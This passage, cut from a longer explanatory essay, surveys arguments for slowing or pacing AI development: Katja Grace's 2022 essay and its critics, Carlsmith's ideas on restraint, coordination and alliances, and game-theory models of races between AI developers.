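- the length of "crunch time", the period just before that, when developers have nearly critical systems to study
- how careful the companies that build critical systems are
- how willing those companies are to coordinate instead of racing

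One action can improve some of these and harm others. If a careful leading company slows down alone, critical systems arrive slightly later, but less careful companies build them. A short American moratorium might also delay critical systems slightly but shorten crunch time, because companies would catch up quickly once it ended.

To illustrate this catching up, Stein-Perlman describes a company that would normally multiply its training computation by ten each year but can only double it under a limit. After two years, its training computation has grown fourfold instead of a hundredfold, so it is behind by a factor of 25. If the limit is removed and the chips are available, the company can increase its computation by much more than ten times a year until it has closed most of the gap. The worry is that an overhang, the unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a delay, could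 make later progress sudden.

Crunch time is hard to use as a guide. In 2023, Stein-Perlman believed it hadn't begun and expected to see it coming perhaps a year ahead. One reader replied that it had already started, and another asked what signs would show whether it had.

### Restraint that depends on safety

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, moved the emphasis from speed to safety. He defined "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. In his account, a civilisation also needs safety progress, which widens the range of systems it can build safely, and risk evaluation, which shows where that range ends. He illustrated the three with the exploration of a dark cave full of toxic slime, where safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation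 is a torch for finding it, and restraint is not walking forward until the way is clear.

On this account, nobody needs to slow down while AI stays within the safe range. A global pause is one form of restraint. Others include caution by a single company, limits on computing power or money, voluntary agreements, government enforcement, and social pressure such as boycotts.

Carlsmith's 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes individual from collective restraint. In individual restraint, a company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by spending its spare time on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it, perhaps while continuing to share safety research. A company can do either without anyone else's agreement, but this doesn't stop other companies from carrying on. Collective restraint covers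 several developers at once, through an agreement or a regulator.

The essay also distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping dangerous work, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Carlsmith thinks the idea of a single pause is misleading because it suggests that people will solve alignment during the pause and then resume the race as before. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them.

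Green-lighting is easier within one country than between rivals. A company can show its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to a government body that keeps its secrets and builds no AI of its own. Rival countries would each suspect inspectors of passing their methods to the other side. A regime that only stops AI development avoids this problem, but it offers no way to approve safe systems.

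Even under a strict limit on computing power, AI would make some progress through better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that these halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would need log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings to catch up, which would take roughly 27 months. The estimate's 95% range is 5 to 14 months per halving, which gives a range of 17 to 47 months. Unless AI systems were doing the research, algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real halt, because fewer people and chips would be available for experiments.

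Carlsmith also wants to steer development toward narrower or less independent systems that bring many of the same benefits. He suspects that people who favour this underestimate how much they would have to give up.

### Pacing, and the option to slow

By 2026 many people inside AI companies preferred the word "pacing". In June, Anthropic said developers should establish a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools for pacing AI development internationally.

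The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained that the statement asked for neither a stop nor a pause. People who disagreed about slowing AI could both sign it, because building a way to slow AI doesn't slow it until someone uses it. One signer from Google, Danny Sawyer, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the statement's wording, quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed because he thought survival required a coordinated slowdown.

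In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also used the word "pacing", but for something more immediate. Their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) called on companies to set up a pacing agreement at once and work together until safety had overtaken the race for capability.

What counts as slow also depends on the speed people expect. Mowshowitz remarked in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that opponents of the July statement wanted AI to go fast, but their idea of fast was not all that fast. If automated research would otherwise fit ten years of progress into one, a rule that spread it over three years would be a severe slowdown compared with that forecast, but AI would still advance more than three times as fast as it does now. Someone who doesn't expect automated research to speed up progress would see no need for the rule, and might never notice it.

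## Katja Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Several other people argued for slowing AI in 2022 before Grace published her essay on 22 December. In the spring, a LessWrong user called lc wrote a post on the subject and knew of no earlier one on the site. lc compared AGI with Iran's nuclear programme as Israel sees it. Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay the weapon through sanctions, sabotage and persuading Iranian scientists to defect, and its strategists wouldn't stop merely because Iran might eventually succeed. Many people on LessWrong thought AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb, and some of them expected alignment research to fail. lc was surprised that they put so little effort into persuading AGI researchers to stop, and found that the idea was almost taboo there.

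lc had tried it once, with EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models for anyone to use. Many of its members already accepted that AGI was dangerous. lc complained in the group's alignment chat channel that they were speeding it up, and then argued politely for an hour or so with Leo Gao and a few others. Some of them admitted that one of their publications had been a mistake, and the group later did more alignment work. (Gao later signed the July 2026 statement on pacing.) lc thought the conversation had helped but couldn't be sure. One chat with people who already agreed is thin evidence about anyone else, and a commenter warned that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs. lc wanted somebody to found an institution that would hold many such conversations and test which approaches worked.

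One commenter who had argued against the idea for years gave two reasons for changing their mind. Their median estimate for when AGI would arrive had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, and they no longer assumed that a slowdown would become easier once the danger was obvious.

Kerry Vaughan made a blunter argument on Twitter, calling the AGI companies the cause of the problem that AI safety exists to solve. Vaughan described a race between the people building AGI and the people learning to align it, in which every working day at OpenAI or DeepMind left less time to solve alignment. Vaughan argued that a company's promise not to deploy a dangerous system wouldn't make up for this lost time, because its papers, trained staff and commercial success help every other developer. Vaughan reported that a number of people in the AI safety community basically agreed but thought that Vaughan, or at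 least leading effective altruists, shouldn't say so.

The thread inspired a LessWrong post by a user writing as "Norman Borlaug", which cited a Metaculus forecast of AGI in 13 years and proposed deliberate overregulation to gain time. About a year later, the user recalled having been quite emotional about the lack of effort, and preferred a more careful plan that would require new systems to be reasonably interpretable and pass a set of safety tests. If enough people came to accept the danger, governments would also cap the computing power used in training and lower the cap over time to offset better algorithms.

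On 8 August, Scott Alexander published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, usually cited as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Why the AI safety movement wasn't doing more to slow AI was the question about AI safety that his readers asked most often. He answered mainly with reasons for caution about a slowdown, so people began to quote him as an opponent. In September he described the post as an overview of different opinions. The following March, in *Open Thread 268*, he said more emphatically that he wasn't against slowing AI and asked people not to cite him as an authority who was. He had written the post because every few weeks someone published an essay calling for a slowdown without specifics, everyone agreed, and nothing happened.

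### What Grace claimed

Grace wrote her essay partly in answer to Alexander. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow any particular kind of AI research. She thought a sensible first guess would be a strong "probably", and that people should think a good deal before dismissing so many options at once. She tentatively guessed that some near-term action would be a good idea, though she could "go either way".

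This modest thesis is much easier to defend than a particular campaign or law, because an objection that defeats one proposal may not apply to the others. For the same reason, someone can accept everything in the essay and still oppose every slowdown that anyone has proposed.

Grace's thesis also depends less on short timelines than Vaughan's argument does. She asks readers to suppose that AI poses a large risk of extinction within their lifetimes, which could mean 2030 or 2070. Her argument depends more on the size of the risk, since a slowdown is hard to justify if AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

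Grace suspected that some people avoided the subject of slowing AI for reasons they wouldn't defend on reflection. Someone who expects AI to bring very long lives may not want to die just before it arrives. Others dislike being on the same side as the Luddites, find the project of building minds fascinating, or feel uneasy about obstructing someone else's work. She also noticed a habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a regulation seems worthless if it misses one dangerous project.

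### Technologies that people held back

One common objection is that people will build any technology that is valuable enough, despite efforts to stop them. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a similar but more careful claim that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture specifies no date, so it is compatible with very long delays.

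Grace answered by listing about ten technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research.

Her most striking medical example is the vaccine for strep A, a bacterial infection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, or roughly 15 million over thirty years. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, but the case shows that one regulator can obstruct a valuable technology for decades. It is an awkward example for advocates of slowing AI, because the caution may have led to a great many deaths. The FDA also already had the power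 to forbid trials, whereas an AI company in 2022 needed nobody's permission to train a larger model.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison in some ways, since it is a large industry with military uses. Alexander wrote that American restrictions had effectively stopped it, which is roughly right about new construction over several decades, but existing reactors kept running and still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Utilities could also burn coal and gas instead. One reader of Grace's essay thought this helped explain why governments had slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops so much more than fossil fuels. People lose little at first by refusing something new, but fossil fuels were already in use across the whole economy. If the reader is right, AI becomes harder to slow each year as businesses build it into their work, however far away AGI is.

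Human genetic engineering is probably her best example. It could make a country more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned one of its own scientists who had edited the genes of babies. The main difference from AI is that the benefits take longer to arrive. A government would wait about twenty years for genetically enhanced children to grow up, while a company can sell a better AI model within months. A single violation is also less serious, since the scientist's experiment affected a few children, whereas one unaligned AGI might kill everyone. A norm that nearly everyone obeys could therefore be good enough for genetic engineering but not for AGI.

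Grace also argued that economic forces are often weak even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, and about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Unlike penicillin, however, AI had several rich companies competing to develop it by 2022.

The list refutes the claim that people never hold back a valuable technology. It is weak evidence of how often they succeed, because Grace was collecting successes. A fair estimate would also count the cases where people were worried but carried on anyway, as they did with fossil fuels and nuclear arsenals.

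### Coordination without a treaty

Alexander thought an agreement with China on AI sounded very hard to reach. Grace replied that a treaty is only one way for many people to end up making the same choice. One of her examples is that the whole world coordinates on eating almost no sand. Nobody has to enforce this, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it and everyone knows that. If building AGI would probably kill the builder along with everyone else, good information might be enough to stop most people.

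Other examples work through social pressure. People don't wear Victorian clothes, even if they find them beautiful, because it would seem strange. Some norms about acceptable speech spread even though few people accept the reasons for them, because people risk criticism for not supporting the norm as well as for breaking it. Grace thought a widespread feeling that AI research was bad could similarly discourage people who weren't worried about it from doing it, or lead many governments to pass similar laws without a central agreement.

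A reader objected that nobody faces a simple choice between building AGI and not building it. A company decides whether to make a system slightly better than the current best one. Usually the new system draws nicer pictures or predicts protein shapes more accurately, and nobody dies. Eventually one of these steps may be fatal, but no one knows which. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can still take it.

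The risk therefore depends heavily on the number of capable developers. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a fatal step to be safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a hundred, it is more than 99%. Good information lowers the 5%, and stigma or regulation can stop a developer that has made the mistake. The sand example relies on information alone, so it is a good guide only if the danger is so plain that hardly anyone misjudges it.

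This premise depends more on a high chance of doom than on a short timeline. A short timeline may even weaken it, because norms usually take time to spread without a central authority. Grace also made simple game-theory models of a race between developers, which suggest that it is often unclear whether going faster would help even the developer doing it.

### Persuading people outside the field

Grace had never had much trouble explaining the argument for AI risk to strangers, including a lot of Uber drivers, though many people she spoke to thought it was too subtle for the public. A make-up artist gave her a long speech about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her and pointed to a copy of *Homo Deus* on the front seat. Critch had found much the same with drivers, academics and people at social events, and thought the basic argument was simple: things smarter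 than people could outwit them and cause trouble. Grace suspected that the firmest sceptics of AI risk were mostly intellectuals in circles close to the AI safety community.

These conversations show that people can follow the argument, but not that they would give anything up because of it. One reader of the essay asked for careful polls that also presented counterarguments, since majority support for an expensive programme can collapse once the question mentions higher taxes. The reader also thought public concern in 2022 was weak compared with concern about climate change or nuclear war, and that governments had kept using fossil fuels and kept their nuclear weapons despite that stronger concern. According to the reader, President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* near the end of his term and decided to ignore the matter because it wasn't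 an immediate threat.

That reader concluded that the opinion of scientists and officials mattered most. If they came to see the risk as high, governments might spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research, as they already do to support their chip industries. Better evidence of danger would then help more than further conversations with strangers. Another reader replied that opposition to genetically modified food had also been weaker than concern about climate change but had still slowed the technology.

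Grace found more support among researchers. She pointed to how seriously the machine-learning researchers in her 2022 survey took the risk of extinction, and to the people from AI safety who had gone on to work at or run AI companies. Both facts show that people inside the field can come to believe in the risk and still go on building AI. Grace acknowledged this gap between belief and action, and thought it wasn't hard to help people organise and act on beliefs they already held. lc's conversation with EleutherAI is slight evidence for her view, but the founding of three leading AI companies by people who worried about AI safety is stronger evidence against it.

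### Poorly informed rules

If the public became alarmed, politicians might respond with rules they didn't understand very well. Grace thought such rules would still slow AI, partly because of her own experience. She estimated that European data rules and ethics board requirements accounted for more than half the work of her survey of researchers, although the survey was harmless.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* challenges this premise with an example from environmental law. The main American law on environmental review, as officials enforce it, has exemptions that speed up many oil and gas projects but few similar renewable projects. A rule with a good purpose can hold back the better technology more than the worse one. The essay also describes a scenario in which the United States, out of fear, shuts down all its AI companies but cannot stop research everywhere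 else.

A rule might also push researchers toward a different path to AGI. One of Grace's readers guessed, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer. Researchers who couldn't build larger models would look for better algorithms, and might find the idea the field was missing.

The objections weaken the argument that slowing AI through regulation would make the world safer, because getting a specific kind of delay requires a regulator who understands AI fairly well. They don't really contradict Grace's narrower claim that regulators can slow a broad field without understanding it.

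### The same standard of ambition

Grace's strongest view was that people shouldn't judge slowing AI and aligning it by such different standards. In the mocking dialogue that opens her essay, a group spends fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, then gives up because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

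Alexander had heard the same argument from AI policy researchers. When he told them how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it would be harder than technical alignment, and he conceded the point.

The two efforts are equally ambitious but carry different risks. A failed alignment project usually wastes some money and several people's time, though it can also make AI more capable. A failed political campaign can leave behind enemies and bad laws, and may make a later campaign harder. These risks are a good reason to plan a campaign carefully and not leave it to individuals acting alone. But they don't justify refusing to think about one, which is what Grace objected to. She compared this attitude to that of a friend who is invited to the beach and finds a new obstacle each time someone solves the last one.

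Her point about ambition applies however soon advanced AI arrives. It is strongest for people who think alignment is very hard, since they have already accepted poor odds of solving it.

### Friends in the AI companies

Alexander's title comes from an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell did capabilities work, Greenpeace did safety work, and everyone went to the same parties. AI safety was like that in 2022. Two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Shane Legg, an early proponent of AI safety, had co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI had presented itself as a protection against dangerous AI. OpenAI researchers who wanted even more caution had left to found Anthropic, and most of its first $580 million came from effective altruists and people in related circles who found its promises about safety convincing.

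This alliance had benefits. The companies paid for safety research, gave their safety teams access to the newest models, and were willing to discuss joint policies, such as one on publishing dangerous results. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that he might pause near superintelligence so that the best scientists could study the system. Most future alignment researchers would come from the wider field of AI, which was neutral or friendly toward safety at the time. Alexander feared that if the safety community attacked the companies, AI researchers might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming the companies would also do the most harm to those capable of feeling shame. He called the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

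Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, gave a stronger version of this warning in a passage that Grace quotes. He expected an attempt to slow AGI research by regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to do lasting damage by making AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". In a comment on lc's post, he described how this might happen. A worried person tells a researcher to stop hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells them to go away, and from then on ignores even a much better version of the argument.

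Grace first objected to describing a push to slow AI as a betrayal of AI researchers. She argued that researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think AI could, so asking them to be careful is cooperating with them. They also have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it odd to call it cooperation when one side kept quiet about what it wanted while the other built dangerous AI. If people were worried that AI companies might retaliate, she thought they should say they feared punishment rather than that they would be "defecting". She worried that the word itself would make researchers feel betrayed, just as someone who called every evening with friends "cheating" would hurt their partner.

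She also asked who "we" were supposed to be. Even if the AI safety community had to stay friendly with the companies, most people don't belong to it. They have as much at stake, and some of them could campaign for a slowdown without betraying anyone.

Grace's reply answers the moral charge well, but Byrnes was mostly predicting how researchers would react, and they can react angrily even to a fair request. Grace accepted that they might and gave some reasons to expect better, such as the survey results. Campaigners from outside the community would not necessarily avoid the problem either, because an angry researcher may not distinguish between groups of critics. The number of AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Byrnes's prediction. However, the statement's wording was mild, and the signatories were presumably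 the most sympathetic employees.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply that borrowed Alexander's title, offers another explanation for the friendship. Both sides believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. The reply compares AI safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and safer pipelines, and who might well go to the same parties as oil executives. Most environmentalists instead want a different source of energy, or less energy altogether. The reply expresses hope for more people in AI who resemble those seeking a different source of energy, and who would work directly on disease, ageing or abundant energy without assuming that somebody must build AGI first. Grace similarly suggested that narrow medical AI might do a lot for people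 alive today.

If this explanation is right, the alliance depends on shared beliefs as well as tactics, and someone who stops believing that AGI is the route to a good future has less reason to protect the alliance. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, drew the opposite lesson from Alexander's comparison. He told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust the industry, yet some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad.

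A commenter on lc's post had used climate change to argue for patience. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm. Limiting them would be far harder if the only recognised experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives, which was roughly the situation with AI in 2022. The commenter had therefore wanted to convince the industry before anyone called for a ban. This was the commenter whose median fell from 2040 to 2030, which left much less time for such a plan.

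The harm a quarrel does also depends on how soon AGI arrives. A bad reputation among graduate students matters little if AGI arrives before they finish their training. Losing access to the leading companies' models would matter more in that case, because those companies would probably build it.

### Allies who oppose AI for other reasons

Alexander had suggested that a coalition to slow AI might include campaigners for fair algorithms, conservatives who dislike technology, trade unions and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. He also considered rules that would let only three large companies research AGI, very slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian", he hated this idea but would go along with it if necessary. Another possibility was privacy laws, which would slow AI by limiting the use of people's data, without attacking the companies directly.

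In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest on the website ArtStation against AI-generated art, and some of them planned to hire a lobbyist. Matthew Barnett, who was sympathetic to many of Grace's arguments, responded in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. He worried about people who would help pass the artists' preferred laws because any delay seemed better than nothing. He did not object to telling the artists that he also wanted to delay AI, but for a different reason.

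AI progress depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and Barnett thought that restricting one of them would change the kind of AI people build. He imagined a copyright law that let companies train commercial models only on public domain material. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Companies might also lose data that would help with alignment, since current models learn human values largely by imitating what people write. A country that adopted poor rules might find them hard to replace.

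Several readers thought he had misdescribed the artists. Many wanted companies to ask permission or pay for their work, which is much less restrictive than a ban on modern data. Others said the important question was whether the law would hurt alignment research more than dangerous research, and they doubted it would. Some also objected that the AI safety community can't choose which regulations a country adopts. At best it might have a say, along with others who will all want something slightly different.

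One reply shows how a limit on data or computing power could be either too loose or too strict. It distinguishes three amounts of these resources:

- the amount needed to build AGI by brute force, using methods that nobody fully understands
- the smaller amount needed by someone who has found the right algorithms but makes no attempt at alignment
- the amount needed to build an aligned AGI, which is larger than the second because safety precautions use extra resources

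The commenter guessed that brute force needs the most, so the best limit would fall between the amount needed for an aligned AGI and the amount needed for brute force. A looser limit would let somebody produce an unaligned AGI by scale alone. A stricter one could make an aligned AGI impossible to build while an unaligned one remained possible. A limit so strict that nobody could build any AGI would gain time, but lifting it gradually would lead into the range where only an unaligned AGI could be built. Nobody knows the three amounts, and the commenter wasn't certain even of their order, so the model can't be used to choose a particular limit, though it does give a reason to consider more than the length of the delay.

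Barnett made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, he thought helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed laws would be "desperate, but sensible". With more time, he thought there would be other chances to regulate AI openly because of the risk of extinction, which he considered a natural thing for people to care about. The case for accepting almost any ally therefore depends more on short timelines than any argument in Grace's essay does.

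Allies may not want the measures that would reduce the risk. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that a privacy movement that thinks AI takeover is nonsense will ask for privacy rules. It has no particular reason to demand a limit on model size, and its supporters might oppose one.

Working without allies also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety community worked mostly behind the scenes for years, leaving a gap in public debate that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals then filled.

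Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, later reviewed Grace's essay and called it one of the most important posts of 2022. He thought most of its arguments were good and that alliances were probably a good idea. But he had since watched people around him argue for slowing AI in ways that felt much more rhetorical, citing lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the effect on romantic relationships. Habryka thought anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would have to oppose a huge share of technological progress. He had felt drawn to such arguments himself and found it hard to work with allies without absorbing their beliefs. Barnett, who was outside the consensus, complained more harshly in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the effective altruism community.

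Habryka and Grace also start from different rules of thumb. Grace thinks slowing a dangerous technology is good on almost any view of the world, whereas racing to build it is good only if a rather specific theory is correct. Habryka credits technological progress with most of humanity's success, and concludes that people need very strong reasons to stop almost any technology. He thinks the risk of extinction is a strong enough reason, but that the artists' complaints are not.

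## Whether a race between developers defeats the case for slowing

The argument for racing is that somebody will build dangerous AI regardless, so it had better be somebody careful. In Alexander's version, as Grace summarises it, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, leaving people elsewhere to determine whether the world survives and whose values shape its future. Similarly, public criticism could hold back only the more careful companies.

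The race between developers is still the standard reply to calls for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement against building superintelligence. An American think tank replied that a unilateral moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Amodei wants AI development to slow down but also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, as Bauschard notes in *The Race to What?* (2026).

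The objection is weaker when the race is between companies in the same country, because their government can make all of them follow the same rule, while no government can do that to both the United States and China. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation for this reason.

### Grace's three games

Grace answered by asking what game the players are actually in. Suppose Alice and Bob each own 10 units of wealth and must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. The table gives Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are symmetric.

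| Plain arms race | Bob builds | Bob holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice builds | −1 | 9 |
| Alice holds back | −10 | 0 |

If Bob builds, Alice loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. If Bob holds back, she gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. She should build in either case, and so should Bob, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually mean by an arms race.

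In the second game, everyone loses their 10 units if anyone builds.

| Certain destruction | Bob builds | Bob holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice builds | −11 | −11 |
| Alice holds back | −10 | 0 |

Building is now worse for Alice than not building, whatever Bob does. Someone who thinks AGI means near-certain death therefore has no reason to race, even if everyone else is racing.

In the third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the players survive, the rules of the plain arms race apply, so each payoff is the average of the corresponding payoffs in the two games above.

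| Even odds of destruction | Bob builds | Bob holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice builds | −6 | −1 |
| Alice holds back | −10 | 0 |

Here Alice should do whatever Bob does. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. They can both build or both hold back, and both prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

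### How large the risk has to be

Grace made up these numbers and warned that the real boundaries between the games would differ. A general rule follows from her payoffs, though she didn't work one out. Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everything and *L* each player's loss if it does.

If Alice builds alone, she loses 1 for certain, gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, and loses a further *L* with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is 9 − *p*(10 + *L*). Mutual restraint gives her 0, so building alone is better for her only if *p* is below 9/(10 + *L*).

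If Bob builds, Alice gets −1 − *pL* by building too and −10(1 − *p*) − *pL* by holding back. The extinction term is the same either way because Bob has already created the danger, so building is better for Alice whenever *p* is below 90%, however bad extinction is.

| Loss from extinction (*L*) | Always build | Do what the other player does | Never build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | *p* below 45% | 45% to 90% | above 90% |
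| 100 | *p* below 8.2% | 8.2% to 90% | above 90% |
| 1,000 | *p* below 0.9% | 0.9% to 90% | above 90% |

If *L* is 10, extinction is no worse for Alice than losing everything to Bob. In that case, the players are firmly in an arms race at the 5 to 10% chance of doom that the median machine-learning researcher gave in 2022. If extinction is ten times as bad as defeat, the game is still an arms race at 5% but becomes a stag hunt at 10%. For mutual restraint to be stable at 5%, extinction has to be at least 17 times as bad as defeat. Most longtermists would say it is far worse than that. People who agree on the chance of doom can therefore disagree about whether there is any reason to race, because they differ on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

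The rule favors slowing too much in one respect, because it assumes that holding back removes the danger completely, when a slowdown only reduces it. Suppose *L* is 100 and building now carries a 10% risk. If both players wait and the risk falls to 6%, Alice still does better by building alone. She would prefer waiting only if it cut the risk to 2% or less. So the race objection depends partly on how useful the extra time is for alignment research.

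The rule is also too harsh because it assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each project has its own independent chance of causing extinction, Alice adds to the risk by building even when Bob is already building. In that case, with *L* at 100, she should hold back whatever Bob does if each project's risk is above about 8.9%. Carlsmith also notes that mutual restraint can be the only rational outcome if one side's failure at alignment is partly independent of the other's.

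### A 7% risk that still favours safety

Grace also built two larger models in a spreadsheet. In one, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance. In the other, they divide their effort between capabilities and safety. More capabilities work makes a player more likely to finish first. Each player's AGI benefits from that player's own safety work and from a fraction of the other player's.

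One of her examples for the second of these looks like an easy case for racing:

- An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
- Bob puts everything into capabilities.
- Alice has a 50% chance of winning if she does the same, and no chance if she puts everything into safety.
- Bob would be a slightly worse winner. For instance, he has a 5% chance of wasting an aligned AGI on a mediocre future, whereas Alice would always use it well.
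- Half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob's system.

Alice's best choice in the model is to put all her effort into safety and let Bob win.

In a simplified calculation, the expected value is higher if Alice works only on safety than if she races Bob. A good future is worth 1 under Alice and 0.95 under Bob, and anything else is worth 0. If both race, neither AGI is aligned, each player wins half the time, and things go well 86% of the time, which gives an expected value of about 0.84. If Alice works only on safety, Bob wins with a system that has a 50% chance of being aligned. Things then go well 93% of the time, which gives an expected value of about 0.88.

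With the same simplified numbers, though, racing is better than pure safety work if Alice values a good future under Bob at less than 86% of one under her, or if Bob ignores her safety research. When Grace argued with friends about this, they said that the other side might not use the research and that its values would probably be worse, or at least that it might act on them more foolishly. Grace thought that almost any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something like utopia. That is a large assumption about a government that already suppresses dissent. But she claimed only that it is often unclear whether to go faster or slower, and the example supports that.

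### What the players believe and what they can check

In all of these games the players agree about the danger, but real developers don't, and one unworried player is enough to start the race. Suppose *L* is 100, Alice puts the chance of doom at 20%, and Bob puts it at 3%. Bob will build regardless of what Alice does. Once Alice realises this, she should build too, because 20% is well below the 90% threshold.

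Bob might not even want an agreement. In Grace's three games, the only benefit of AI is the chance to take a rival's wealth, so everyone would prefer that nobody built it. If a safe AI were also worth 10 units to each survivor, Bob would expect to gain 5.7 units when both build, and would turn down a deal to stop. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks a player who dismisses alignment risk could make the real situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

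Even players who agree about the danger have to trust each other. With *p* at 10% and *L* at 100, Alice should hold back only if she is at least 80% sure that Bob will too. Inspectors could give her some of that confidence by monitoring large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips. Carlsmith thinks secret research on algorithms would be much harder to detect, and that surveillance thorough enough to rule it out would itself be frightening. Still, he guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building something catastrophic.

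More rivals make this harder, and also make it more likely that one of them misjudges the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 presumably had no chance of building the most advanced systems, since training the largest models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. But the number of serious competitors can grow during a long pause if computing gets cheaper.

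### Later models of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. This choice is closer to most proposals for slowing AI. The model assumes that one of the countries is certain to develop AGI, and that if either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from the added risk.

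Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Acceleration is then worth 30% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If *c*, the expected harm from the catastrophe risk that acceleration adds, is smaller than this, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a game like the stag hunt, where both can keep to the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as coming second instead of first, *c* reaches that threshold when acceleration adds 3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. An overall chance of doom of 5 to 10% could therefore be enough, but only if acceleration accounts for a substantial share of it.

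Timelines matter in a second version, where the countries choose again each round and AGI might arrive in any round. If AGI is probably many rounds away, even countries in a prisoner's dilemma may keep to the normal pace, provided that pace benefits them more in the meantime. Each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Both reasons for patience weaken as AGI gets closer, so the shorter timelines of 2022 made a race harder to avoid, at least for anyone who thought the risk was modest.

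Roussel and colleagues look specifically at a moratorium. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe in their model, and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give the following results:

- Both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.
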